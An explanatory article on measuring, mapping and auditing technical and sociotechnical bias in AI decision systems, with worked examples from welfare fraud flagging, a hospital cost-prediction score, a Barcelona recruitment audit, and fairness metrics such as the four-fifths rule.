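# Technical and sociotechnical bias in AI systems: how to measure, reduce, monitor and audit it

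## What technical and sociotechnical bias mean

An AI system is biased when it, or the process around it, treats some groups of people systematically worse than others. Employers use AI to rank job applicants, hospitals to identify patients who need extra care, welfare agencies to choose claims to investigate, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Much of the research on bias examines the model, the program that turns data about a person into a score or a label. This research covers who is missing from the training data, how scores differ between groups, and for whom the model makes errors. But a group can also fare worse because of how people use the output, which testing the model alone will not detect.

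Take an invented welfare agency. It buys a tool that flags claims for a fraud investigation. The tool checks 1,000 claimants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and it flags 200 in each, or 20%. Caseworkers look at every flag before anyone opens an investigation. They dismiss half of the flags in group A and a fifth of those in group B, which leaves 100 investigations in A and 160 in B. The arithmetic is

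share investigated = share flagged × (1 − share of flags dismissed)

which gives 0.20 × 0.5 = 10% for group A and 0.20 × 0.8 = 16% for group B. The tool's output was equal, and people in group B were still 1.6 times as likely to face an investigation.

*Technical bias* is a measurable, systematic difference between groups in a system's data, scores, errors or outputs. If the agency compares only flag rates, it finds no technical bias here. *Sociotechnical bias* is unequal harm from how people frame, deploy, use and respond to a system, even when its outputs pass a test. The gap between 10% and 16% is sociotechnical bias if the flags were equally sound in both groups.

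Suppose instead that 100 of group A's flags were plain mistakes and only 40 of group B's. Then the caseworkers did their job well, and the bias is technical, because the tool wrongly flagged more people in group A even though it flagged both groups at the same overall rate. Both explanations produce the same final figures of 10% and 16%. To find out which is true, the agency would have to re-examine a sample of dismissed and upheld flags, using reviewers who do not know each claimant's group. Not every difference between groups is unfair. According to *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), that depends on the context, the aims of the process, the law and the effects on the people involved.

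### Earlier ways of sorting bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum drew a similar distinction in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), before machine learning was common in decisions about people. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, restates it briefly. Under its definition, a technology is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so neither a regular error that harms nobody unfairly nor a single unfair result counts. The report separates three origins of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society, institutions or the designers, as when software designers unknowingly write programs that suit boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from solving design problems, for instance from reducing a human quality to a number. Emergent bias appears only in use, often some time after release. The report's example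 is educational software that rewards competition and so disadvantages pupils from more cooperative cultures.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's "technical bias" is narrower than the definition given above. Suppose a hiring model learns from a firm's past decisions that managers preferred men. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this preexisting bias because it started with the managers. Under the broader definition it is technical bias because an analyst can find it in the model's scores. The broader definition also does not cover everything that the workshop report counts as technical. In one of the report's examples, a punch-card voting system's interface and long instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots, but a test of the counting software would have found nothing wrong.

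The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, offers another scheme in its Special Publication 1270, which is voluntary guidance. There Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three categories:

- Systemic bias comes from the normal procedures of institutions, which can favour one group without anyone's conscious prejudice. An online application form that blind people cannot use would be an example.
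- Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic error in data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the population. A model that learns from social media posts learns about the users of one platform.
- Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people take when they judge, such as clinging to the first figure they see. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of such a bias does not give them control over it.

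The NIST scheme is useful because it further divides the welfare case into human and systemic bias. Caseworkers may find group A's explanations more believable, which is human bias. Or most of group B may live in a district whose understaffed office upholds any flag it has no time to check. That is systemic bias, and training caseworkers to be fair-minded would do little about it. The agency's dismissal rates look the same in both situations, so it has to find out how each office works before choosing a remedy.

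### Five abstraction traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that competent developers miss this kind of harm because of abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out what surrounds it. Abstraction is essential to computing, but they say that applying it to fairness leads to five mistakes, which they call traps.

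| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only a part of the system that has to be fair | A developer checks risk scores for equal treatment, but judges override the scores |
| Portability | Moving a tool into a different social setting | A court adopts an algorithm that its designers built to predict good hires |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the full meaning of fairness | An employer checks only that each group's selection rate reaches 80% of the highest, though US law goes on to ask whether the test relates to the job |
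| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the people around it | Judges who see a danger score at sentencing begin to give rehabilitation less weight |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be a technology | A court orders a risk tool to reduce pre-trial detention when it could release people charged with non-violent crimes by default |

The welfare agency is in the framing trap. Selbst and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a developer guarantees that a pre-trial risk tool will keep racial disparity below some percentage if the court uses the recommended cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the tool only some of the time in effect moves the cut-offs, which weakens the guarantee. If the judge also departs from the tool more readily for one group, the guarantee may be meaningless. The developer also made no promise about release, bail or detention,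 which are the outcomes the defendant experiences.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and from the sociology of technology. They do not measure how often developers fall into each trap, so their list works better as a set of questions than as a finding about the industry. They suggest asking the questions in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They concede that nobody can model the whole of society and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction, so they propose drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. For the welfare agency, that would mean including both the tool and the caseworkers' review.

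### One system can have both

According to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, earlier work mostly studied bias in humans and bias in AI independently. But the two can occur together, and they can add up or cancel out. If the welfare tool had flagged 20% of group A and 12.5% of group B, and the caseworkers had dismissed flags at the same rates as before, 10% of each group would have been investigated. An analyst would have found a bias in the tool's flags but none in the investigations. If the agency then retrained its caseworkers to dismiss flags at the same rate for both groups, the tool's bias would show up in the investigations too.

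Checking each part of a system separately can miss bias in the whole. The textbook chapter *Science and Technology Studies* summarizes this as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who pass both a résumé screen and a skills test, and each of these passes exactly half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. If the same 500 men pass both, 500 men get interviews. If the two results are independent among women, only about 250 women do. The combined process then selects men at about twice the rate of women, even though each component passes both groups at the same rate.

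Sociotechnical bias can often be measured, but the analyst needs data from outside the model. In the hiring example, the analyst needs to link two sets of results for each applicant. The welfare case requires a log of what happened to every flag, with the claimant's group, the office and the reason if the flag was dismissed. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), a case study of a real recruitment process, argues that statistics about a model often don't account for how the organisation around it works. It proposes tracing how information passes between the software and the people.

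The review *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) describes a widely used health care score that took the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the score underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Testing the score against costs would not reveal this, so researchers had to compare it with how ill the patients were.

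Some harm is harder to count. Schwartz and colleagues note that people whose first language is not English are less likely to use a voice assistant, so the records that developers later train on contain fewer of them. People who gave up on a service do not appear in its logs, so finding them takes a survey or another source. Counting can only partly establish whether a claimant had a fair chance to contest a flag.

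### The dispute over the word

Some researchers would rather not call any of this "bias". In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average value differs from the true value, whether or not anyone is treated unjustly. The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of delivery estimates that are always a few hours too early. The textbook avoids the social sense of the word where it can, because different disciplines understand it differently, and uses "demographic disparities" instead. It also discusses at length whether a disparity is justified and whom it hurts, and using the neutral term keeps those questions separate from measuring the disparity.

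Ahmad and colleagues keep the word "bias" and give it a formal test. They call a system biased if, for some protected trait such as race or sex, at least one widely accepted fairness metric shows a difference above zero. In symbols, F(Ŷ, Y, A) > 0 for some metric F, where Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the actual outcome and A is the trait. This lets two analysts with the same data and metrics agree on whether a system is biased. But taken literally, the test would label almost every system biased, since chance alone produces small differences in any sample. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that in small groups, standard metrics frequently show violations that are essentially noise. The formula also has no term for the caseworker. An analyst could detect the gap in the welfare case by replacing Ŷ with the final decision, but only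 if someone had collected the final decisions.

Schwartz and colleagues hold that the narrow, statistical view of bias does not convey the full range of risks. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, accepts that bias is a deviation, that unfairness is a moral judgement, and that writers should stop conflating the two. The paper objects to treating bias as an isolated flaw in the software, because that decides in advance who has to act and with what tools. In the welfare case, the provider can truthfully point to equal flag rates, and the agency can truthfully answer that it bought a tool that passed its test, which leaves nobody responsible for the six-point gap. Arriagada-Bruneau therefore proposes "bias management", in which institutions govern bias as a lasting condition rather than expecting to remove it once and for all.

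The statisticians seem right that "bias" should not have two meanings, and their critics seem right that the unequal harm described by the second meaning still needs to be addressed. We can separate the meanings by using "technical bias" for what an analyst can find in the system and "sociotechnical bias" for the unequal harm that arises around it. These definitions don't settle who is responsible for addressing that harm.

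### Who does what, and when

Two organisations usually share that responsibility. The *provider* builds or sells the system, and the *deployer* uses it to make or support decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own hiring tool is both a provider and a deployer. The welfare agency is only a deployer, but it controls the step where the harm arose.

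A *protected group* consists of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, age or disability. Comparing groups works better for some of these traits than for others. Schwartz and colleagues point out that under US disability law the question is often whether a test screened out an individual because of a disability, which equal group averages can hide.

They also divide a system's life into four stages. In pre-design, an organisation decides what the problem is, whether to use AI to address it and which data to use. In design and development, a team builds and trains the model and assesses its bias before release. Deployment begins when people start to use the system. Test and evaluation takes place throughout the other three stages, and the team can return to pre-design because of the results.

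Bias audits and continuous monitoring recur throughout a system's life. A *bias audit* examines whether a system treats groups unequally at a given time. An outside body or the organisation's own staff may carry it out. *Continuous monitoring* repeatedly measures a system in use, with preset limits that trigger an investigation when a result crosses them. The idea of checking for bias after release predates current AI technology. In 1996, Friedman and colleagues advised designers to log biases the way they log software bugs, since some would come to light only after the first release.

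Both checks depend on who holds the records. The AI Act defines a "post-market monitoring system" as the work a provider does to collect and review experience with its systems in use. If the provider of the welfare tool reviewed only the tool's output, it could find 20% in both groups for years and miss the dismissals, which are in the agency's case files.

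## Mapping the whole decision process before measuring anything

The welfare agency might have noticed its uneven dismissals sooner if someone had followed a claim from arrival to closure. A process map shows each stage a claim passes through, who controls it and what evidence it leaves. Making one takes interviews and document requests more than statistics. Mapping comes before measurement because an analyst who starts with the data at hand will test only the stages that produced data.

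An organisation first has to know which systems it uses. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide written mainly for health care organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advise listing every algorithm in use or in development and making one senior person responsible for the list. They count any quantitative information shown to a decision-maker as an algorithm, even a simple points score, because staff often don't think of their tools as algorithms. They also suggest searching databases for variable names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "predict".

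### Drawing the map

Mapping starts by identifying the decision, the errors it can produce and who bears them. The welfare agency decides whether to open an investigation. Opening one wrongly harms an honest claimant, while missing a case that needed investigation costs public money. The *Playbook* illustrates this with two hospital decisions. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment uses few resources and missing a critical condition is dangerous, so the analyst should focus most on how often the system misses critical cases in each group. A programme of extra care has few places, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from a patient who does.

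This is also the time to ask whether to automate the decision at all. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes two warning signs. One is that a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information the model would use. The other is that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

The next step is to draw every stage from intake to what finally happens to the person. Intake starts before the software receives any data, because it includes who hears about the service and who manages to complete the form. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that a health programme that offers places equally can still enrol people unequally, because enrolment depends on contact, trust and language. Procedure manuals describe what managers intended, so the person drawing the map should also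 ask the staff who do the work.

For each stage, the map lists who can change it, what records it leaves and who can read them. Asking for a sample record helps because a form may have a "reason" box that nobody fills in. A blank entry is useful because it shows a comparison that nobody can make yet.

The next step is to list the groups at risk. The law identifies some of them, but the *Playbook* suggests also considering others, such as rural patients who live far from care, people who don't speak English and people who belong to several groups at once. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) calls for European law to define intersectional discrimination, which arises from a combination of traits, so that audits can detect it.

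People from these groups should help write the list, because they know about obstacles that don't appear in the data. One health plan that worked with the *Playbook* team set up a committee of providers, employers, policymakers and patients, which wrote a framework for using and buying algorithms. Schwartz and colleagues support this kind of participation but warn that it has pitfalls and won't solve every problem.

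The map should also show whether the data record which group each person belongs to. Where race is missing, US analysts sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates can work for comparing groups but are much less reliable for classifying an individual.

### Examining what the system predicts

The last step is to compare what the system predicts with what the decision-maker needs to know. The *Playbook* calls these the actual target and the ideal target. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, while its software predicts all missed appointments, including those missed by patients who couldn't get there. Emergency departments want to know how urgent a case is, but a common triage index partly predicts how many resources the patient will use, and resource use varies with race and insurance.

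The *Playbook* calls the resulting unfairness "label choice bias", where the label is the variable a model learns to predict. The problem is older than machine learning. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for its staff as a stand-in for strength. These minimums excluded many women who might have passed a strength test.

To detect a wrong target, someone has to name the ideal one, find data that reflect it more closely, and compare those data with the scores. Researchers did this with the health care score that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

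### The score that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to find candidates. Such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s, by industry estimates. Researchers could rarely examine how one worked, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's inputs, scores and outcomes at a large academic hospital for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

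The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

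The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These gaps arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

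To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the gap, but a real model cannot predict next year's health perfectly. They therefore also trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the target:

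| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, which then accounted for less of the spending and more of the disease. Whether that is better depends on the programme's purpose. The researchers accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money, but its stated goal was to find people with complex health needs. This is why the decision has to be on the map before anyone examines the target.

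The doctors' review did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each score band. The paper calls this a small correction, but its reported P value is 0.83, so chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

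The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include improvements in a future version. However, the 84% reduction comes from the manufacturer's existing data and doesn't show who received care under a corrected score.

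On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health departments told the insurer UnitedHealth to prove that its algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. The following month, the University of Chicago founded an initiative to help health systems list and check their algorithms. The initiative often finds the same fault, an algorithm that predicts the wrong target, as *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* in UChicago News reports. The organisations that ask for its help are not a random sample, so its findings don't show how common wrong targets are in general.

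A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by AI-based clinical decision tools. It required compliance by May 2025, but *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) describes its enforcement as politically uncertain.

Detection now requires less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a method its developers tested on the cost problem with only 1,024 patients. It compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as possible targets, so someone still had to propose the alternatives.

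Even a better target has flaws. A doctor can only diagnose a chronic condition in a patient who turns up, and the people who face the most barriers to care turn up less often. The *Playbook* therefore recommends checking scores against several measures, including laboratory results.

### A recruitment process with seven stages

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send each employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The audit began with a map:

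| Stage | Who controls it | What the agency could not see or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements exclude a group, because no protocol existed for reviewing them |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency | How one analyst's decisions compare with another's |
| 3. The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | Which keywords the analyst chose |
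| 4. The analyst searches the platform | Analyst and vendor | How the platform matches and ranks people, and whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | Vendor | Who was missing from the results |
| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst included or rejected someone |
| 7. The employer interviews and decides | Employer | What happened to most candidates after the shortlist |

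A simple check of the outcome finds no problem. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But this comparison rests on weak records, because the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist. Shortlisting, which the agency did record, differed by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
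|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The impact ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs fall below 0.8, the US guideline's threshold for adverse impact. Spanish and EU law set no such threshold, and a ratio of 0.786 is close enough to 0.8 to need caution. The ratio for women aged 46 to 55 compared with men of the same age was also below 0.8, at 0.77.

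Galdón-Clavell contrasts equal hiring with unequal shortlisting to argue that overall figures hide disparities. The contrast only partly supports this, because it compares hiring across all jobs with shortlisting for some jobs. In 2017 the overall shortlisting gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points, so a test at that stage would have found it without a breakdown by salary. The choice of stage may therefore have mattered as much as the choice of jobs.

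The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's active labour force. An impact ratio can't reveal this, since a group with no candidates has no selection rate. The auditors found the gap by comparing the records with an official labour force survey. The agency may have failed to reach older people, searches or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. An exact zero among so many records makes the last explanation plausible, and the original registration files might confirm or rule it out.

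The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so the falling overall rate doesn't explain all of the change. The audit could not establish whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs had changed. Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. The ratios in the table pool all five years, so they may not describe the process in 2022.

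### How far the Barcelona findings go

The records give candidates' level of education but no other information about their qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. Analysts shortlisted people in the higher education categories at rates about 40% below those of high school graduates, and women were the majority in several of those categories. A preference against overqualified candidates could therefore lower women's shortlisting rate even if no one considered sex.

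Gender is missing from 24% of records, but the paper also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave only about 3% of 497,000 without a gender. The figures are hard to reconcile unless the 24% refers to something other than candidate-vacancy pairs. The significance tests assume independent observations, but entries for the same person are not independent, so the reported P values probably overstate the certainty. This matters most for non-binary candidates, whose ratio of 0.295 is based on 285 entries and about 10 shortlistings, a result Galdón-Clavell calls indicative.

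The audit also could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, so it doesn't show that the software caused the unequal results it found.

Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, sells audits, and the paper recommends continuous evaluation that outside providers could support. This is a reason to read the recommendation carefully, but the figures support the narrower point that a single year's result would have misled the agency. The work was part of an EU-funded research project whose terms limited it to bias and fairness.

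### What the vendor knew and the agency did not

TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditor its matching method, the weight it placed on each signal or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The agency did not know whether the platform looked for exact words or estimated similarity in meaning. If a search for "site manager" returned few women, the agency could not tell whether few suitable women had registered or whether the platform had missed those who described the same work differently.

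Like the provider of the welfare tool, the vendor cannot see part of the decision process. The agency has records of how analysts used the search results, and the employers know whom they hired.

Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and operational data a condition of purchase. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. But the vendor's secrecy explains only part of what Barcelona Activa could not see. Without any help from TalentClue, it could have logged its analysts' keywords and filters, required a reason for each rejection and reviewed vacancies. It could also have saved each list of returned profiles and compared it with the registered candidates who met the vacancy's basic requirements. This would have shown whether some groups rarely appeared, though not how the ranking worked.

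### What a finished map contains

A finished map can fit on a few pages. For the welfare agency, it might contain the entries below.

| Part of the map | A useful entry | A sign of a poor map |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and errors | "Whether to open a fraud investigation; honest claimants bear the cost of a wrong one" | It gives a goal, such as "fight fraud", and nobody who bears an error |
| Stages | Every step from first contact with the agency to the end of any appeal | It starts with the model's input and ends with its score |
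| Control | The office that dismisses flags and the manager who can change its rules | It has a box marked "human review" with no owner |
| Records | Where the dismissal log is, who can read it and what it leaves out | It assumes that a record exists because a procedure requires one |
| Groups | Groups that claimants raised, including those the agency has no data on | It lists only the groups that already have a column in the database |
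| Target | "Predicts whether a caseworker upheld a past flag; we want to know whether the claimant committed fraud" | It says that the tool "predicts risk" |
| Unknowns | Each open question, with the person who could answer it | It has none |

The entry for the target shows a problem that equal flag rates would hide. If an understaffed office in one district upholds flags it has no time to check, a tool trained on upheld flags will rate that district's claimants as more likely to commit fraud.

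One way to test a map is to trace a few closed cases, including some that ended in rejection, using only the records the map names. If those records don't show what happened next in a case, the gap should be added to the map's unknowns. The person responsible for the map should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the software or the agency changes how its staff use it.

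## Choosing fairness measures and testing before release

Once the map is finished, an analyst can choose what to compare between groups. The choice matters because different measures can give conflicting results for the same tool, and often no redesign will resolve the conflict. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, by Berk, Heidari and colleagues, identifies at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible with one another.

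### Counting outcomes and errors

Most fairness measures start from four counts, which the analyst makes separately for each group. For a hiring tool, true positives (TP) are qualified applicants the tool selects, and false negatives (FN) are qualified applicants it rejects. False positives (FP) are unqualified applicants it selects, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified applicants it rejects.

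| Measure | Formula | Harm it can reveal | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | A group gets fewer jobs or places | Groups differ in real need, as when a disease is more common in one of them |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | The same harm, on a relative scale | Nearly everyone succeeds: approval rates of 99% and 90% give 0.91, though the second group's claims fail ten times as often |
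| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Qualified people miss out | The record of who is qualified is itself skewed |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | People without the predicted property get treated as if they had it | A wrong selection costs the person nothing |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | A selection or flag is less reliable for one group | The harm falls on people the tool left out |
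| Calibration by group | Among people with score *s*, a share *s* has the predicted property, in every group | The same score means different things for different groups | The score predicts the wrong target |

The health care score that predicted cost instead of illness is an example of the problem in the last row.

A "positive" result can be bad for the person it concerns. For the welfare agency, a positive is a fraud flag, so the main harm is wrongly flagging honest claimants, which the false positive rate measures. In hiring, the main risk to applicants is being wrongly rejected (a false negative), which the true positive rate reflects.

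Employers often can't calculate error rates, because they learn how well someone does a job only after hiring them. One remedy is a blind review of a random sample of selected and rejected applicants, like the one suggested for the welfare agency's flags. Without a check like this, the employer can compare selection rates but not error rates.

### One tool, two groups

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 are qualified in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

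| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 80 |
| Total selected | 450 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group. But the impact ratio is 24 ÷ 45 = 0.53, well under 0.8. Precision also differs, since a third of the people selected from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth in group A. A manager who notices this may start to distrust group B's candidates.

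Improving one measure makes another worse. To reach 89% precision in group B while still finding 160 qualified people, the tool could select only 20 unqualified people. Its false positive rate in group B would then drop to 2.5%, a quarter of group A's. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8 without changing its selections from group A, the tool would have to select 360 people from group B. At least 160 of them would be unqualified, since the group has only 200 qualified applicants.

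A perfect tool would do even worse on the impact ratio. It would select exactly 500 and 200 people, which gives 0.4.

### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the conflict over precision is a matter of arithmetic. Her result applies to tools that give a yes-or-no answer. For any group,

false positive rate = (qualified ÷ unqualified) × true positive rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

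In group A, this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%. In group B, with the same precision, it gives 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 2.5%. The first factor depends only on the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. If base rates differ, a tool with equal precision and true positive rates across groups must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

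Kleinberg and co-authors proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

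The proof is short enough to follow with the numbers above. If a score is calibrated, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, so the scores in that band add up to the number of qualified people in it. Adding up all the bands, each group's total score equals its number of qualified people. Call the average score of unqualified people *x* and that of qualified people *y*, the same in both groups. Then

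group A: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500, so *x* + *y* = 1

group B: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, so 4*x* + *y* = 1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 3*x* = 0. So *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. With equal base rates, the two lines would be the same equation, and many imperfect scores would satisfy it.

A dispute over COMPAS, a US court tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing further crimes, followed this pattern. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*). The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Both could be right, because the recorded base rates differed. In ProPublica's filtered data, 52.3% of Black defendants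 and 39.1% of White defendants reoffended within two years (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*).

Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whose errors matter most. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) uses COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, to argue that enforcing fairness constraints can require large trade-offs in practice.

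These theorems rule out exact equality on every measure, but they don't justify a gap of any particular size, and a better tool can reduce errors in both groups at once. They also take the base rates as given. If "qualified" means that past managers gave someone a good rating, and those managers underrated group B, the figure of 200 is wrong and so is every error rate calculated from it.

Some analysts try to avoid the conflict by comparing only people with similar qualifications. Ferrara proposes a method for rankings that removes the influence of task-relevant features and tests whether the adjusted ranking still depends on the protected trait. This can distinguish a preference for education from a preference for men. But it can also hide discrimination if access to education was unfair, so analysts have to justify each feature they adjust for.

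### The four-fifths rule

US employers most often encounter the impact ratio through the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with other federal agencies. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance.

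The rule has exceptions. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made a group's applicants atypical. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability, which fall under other laws.

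They are also useful to a team that has not yet picked a model. When two procedures serve the employer's purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A team can make this comparison only if it tests more than one candidate model.

The EEOC's technical assistance document *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to AI selection tools. The rule's legal future is now uncertain. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the Guidelines, though still in effect, rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal job discrimination law. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

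The rule is also statistically unreliable. If two groups of 30 applicants each have a true pass rate of 50%, their observed pass rates will break the rule by chance more than a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates such errors for a range of pass rates and concludes that the rule misses many real cases of adverse impact and often flags fair procedures.

### Testing whether a gap could be chance

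The usual companion to the rule is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap between two selection rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that far from zero only 5% of the time.

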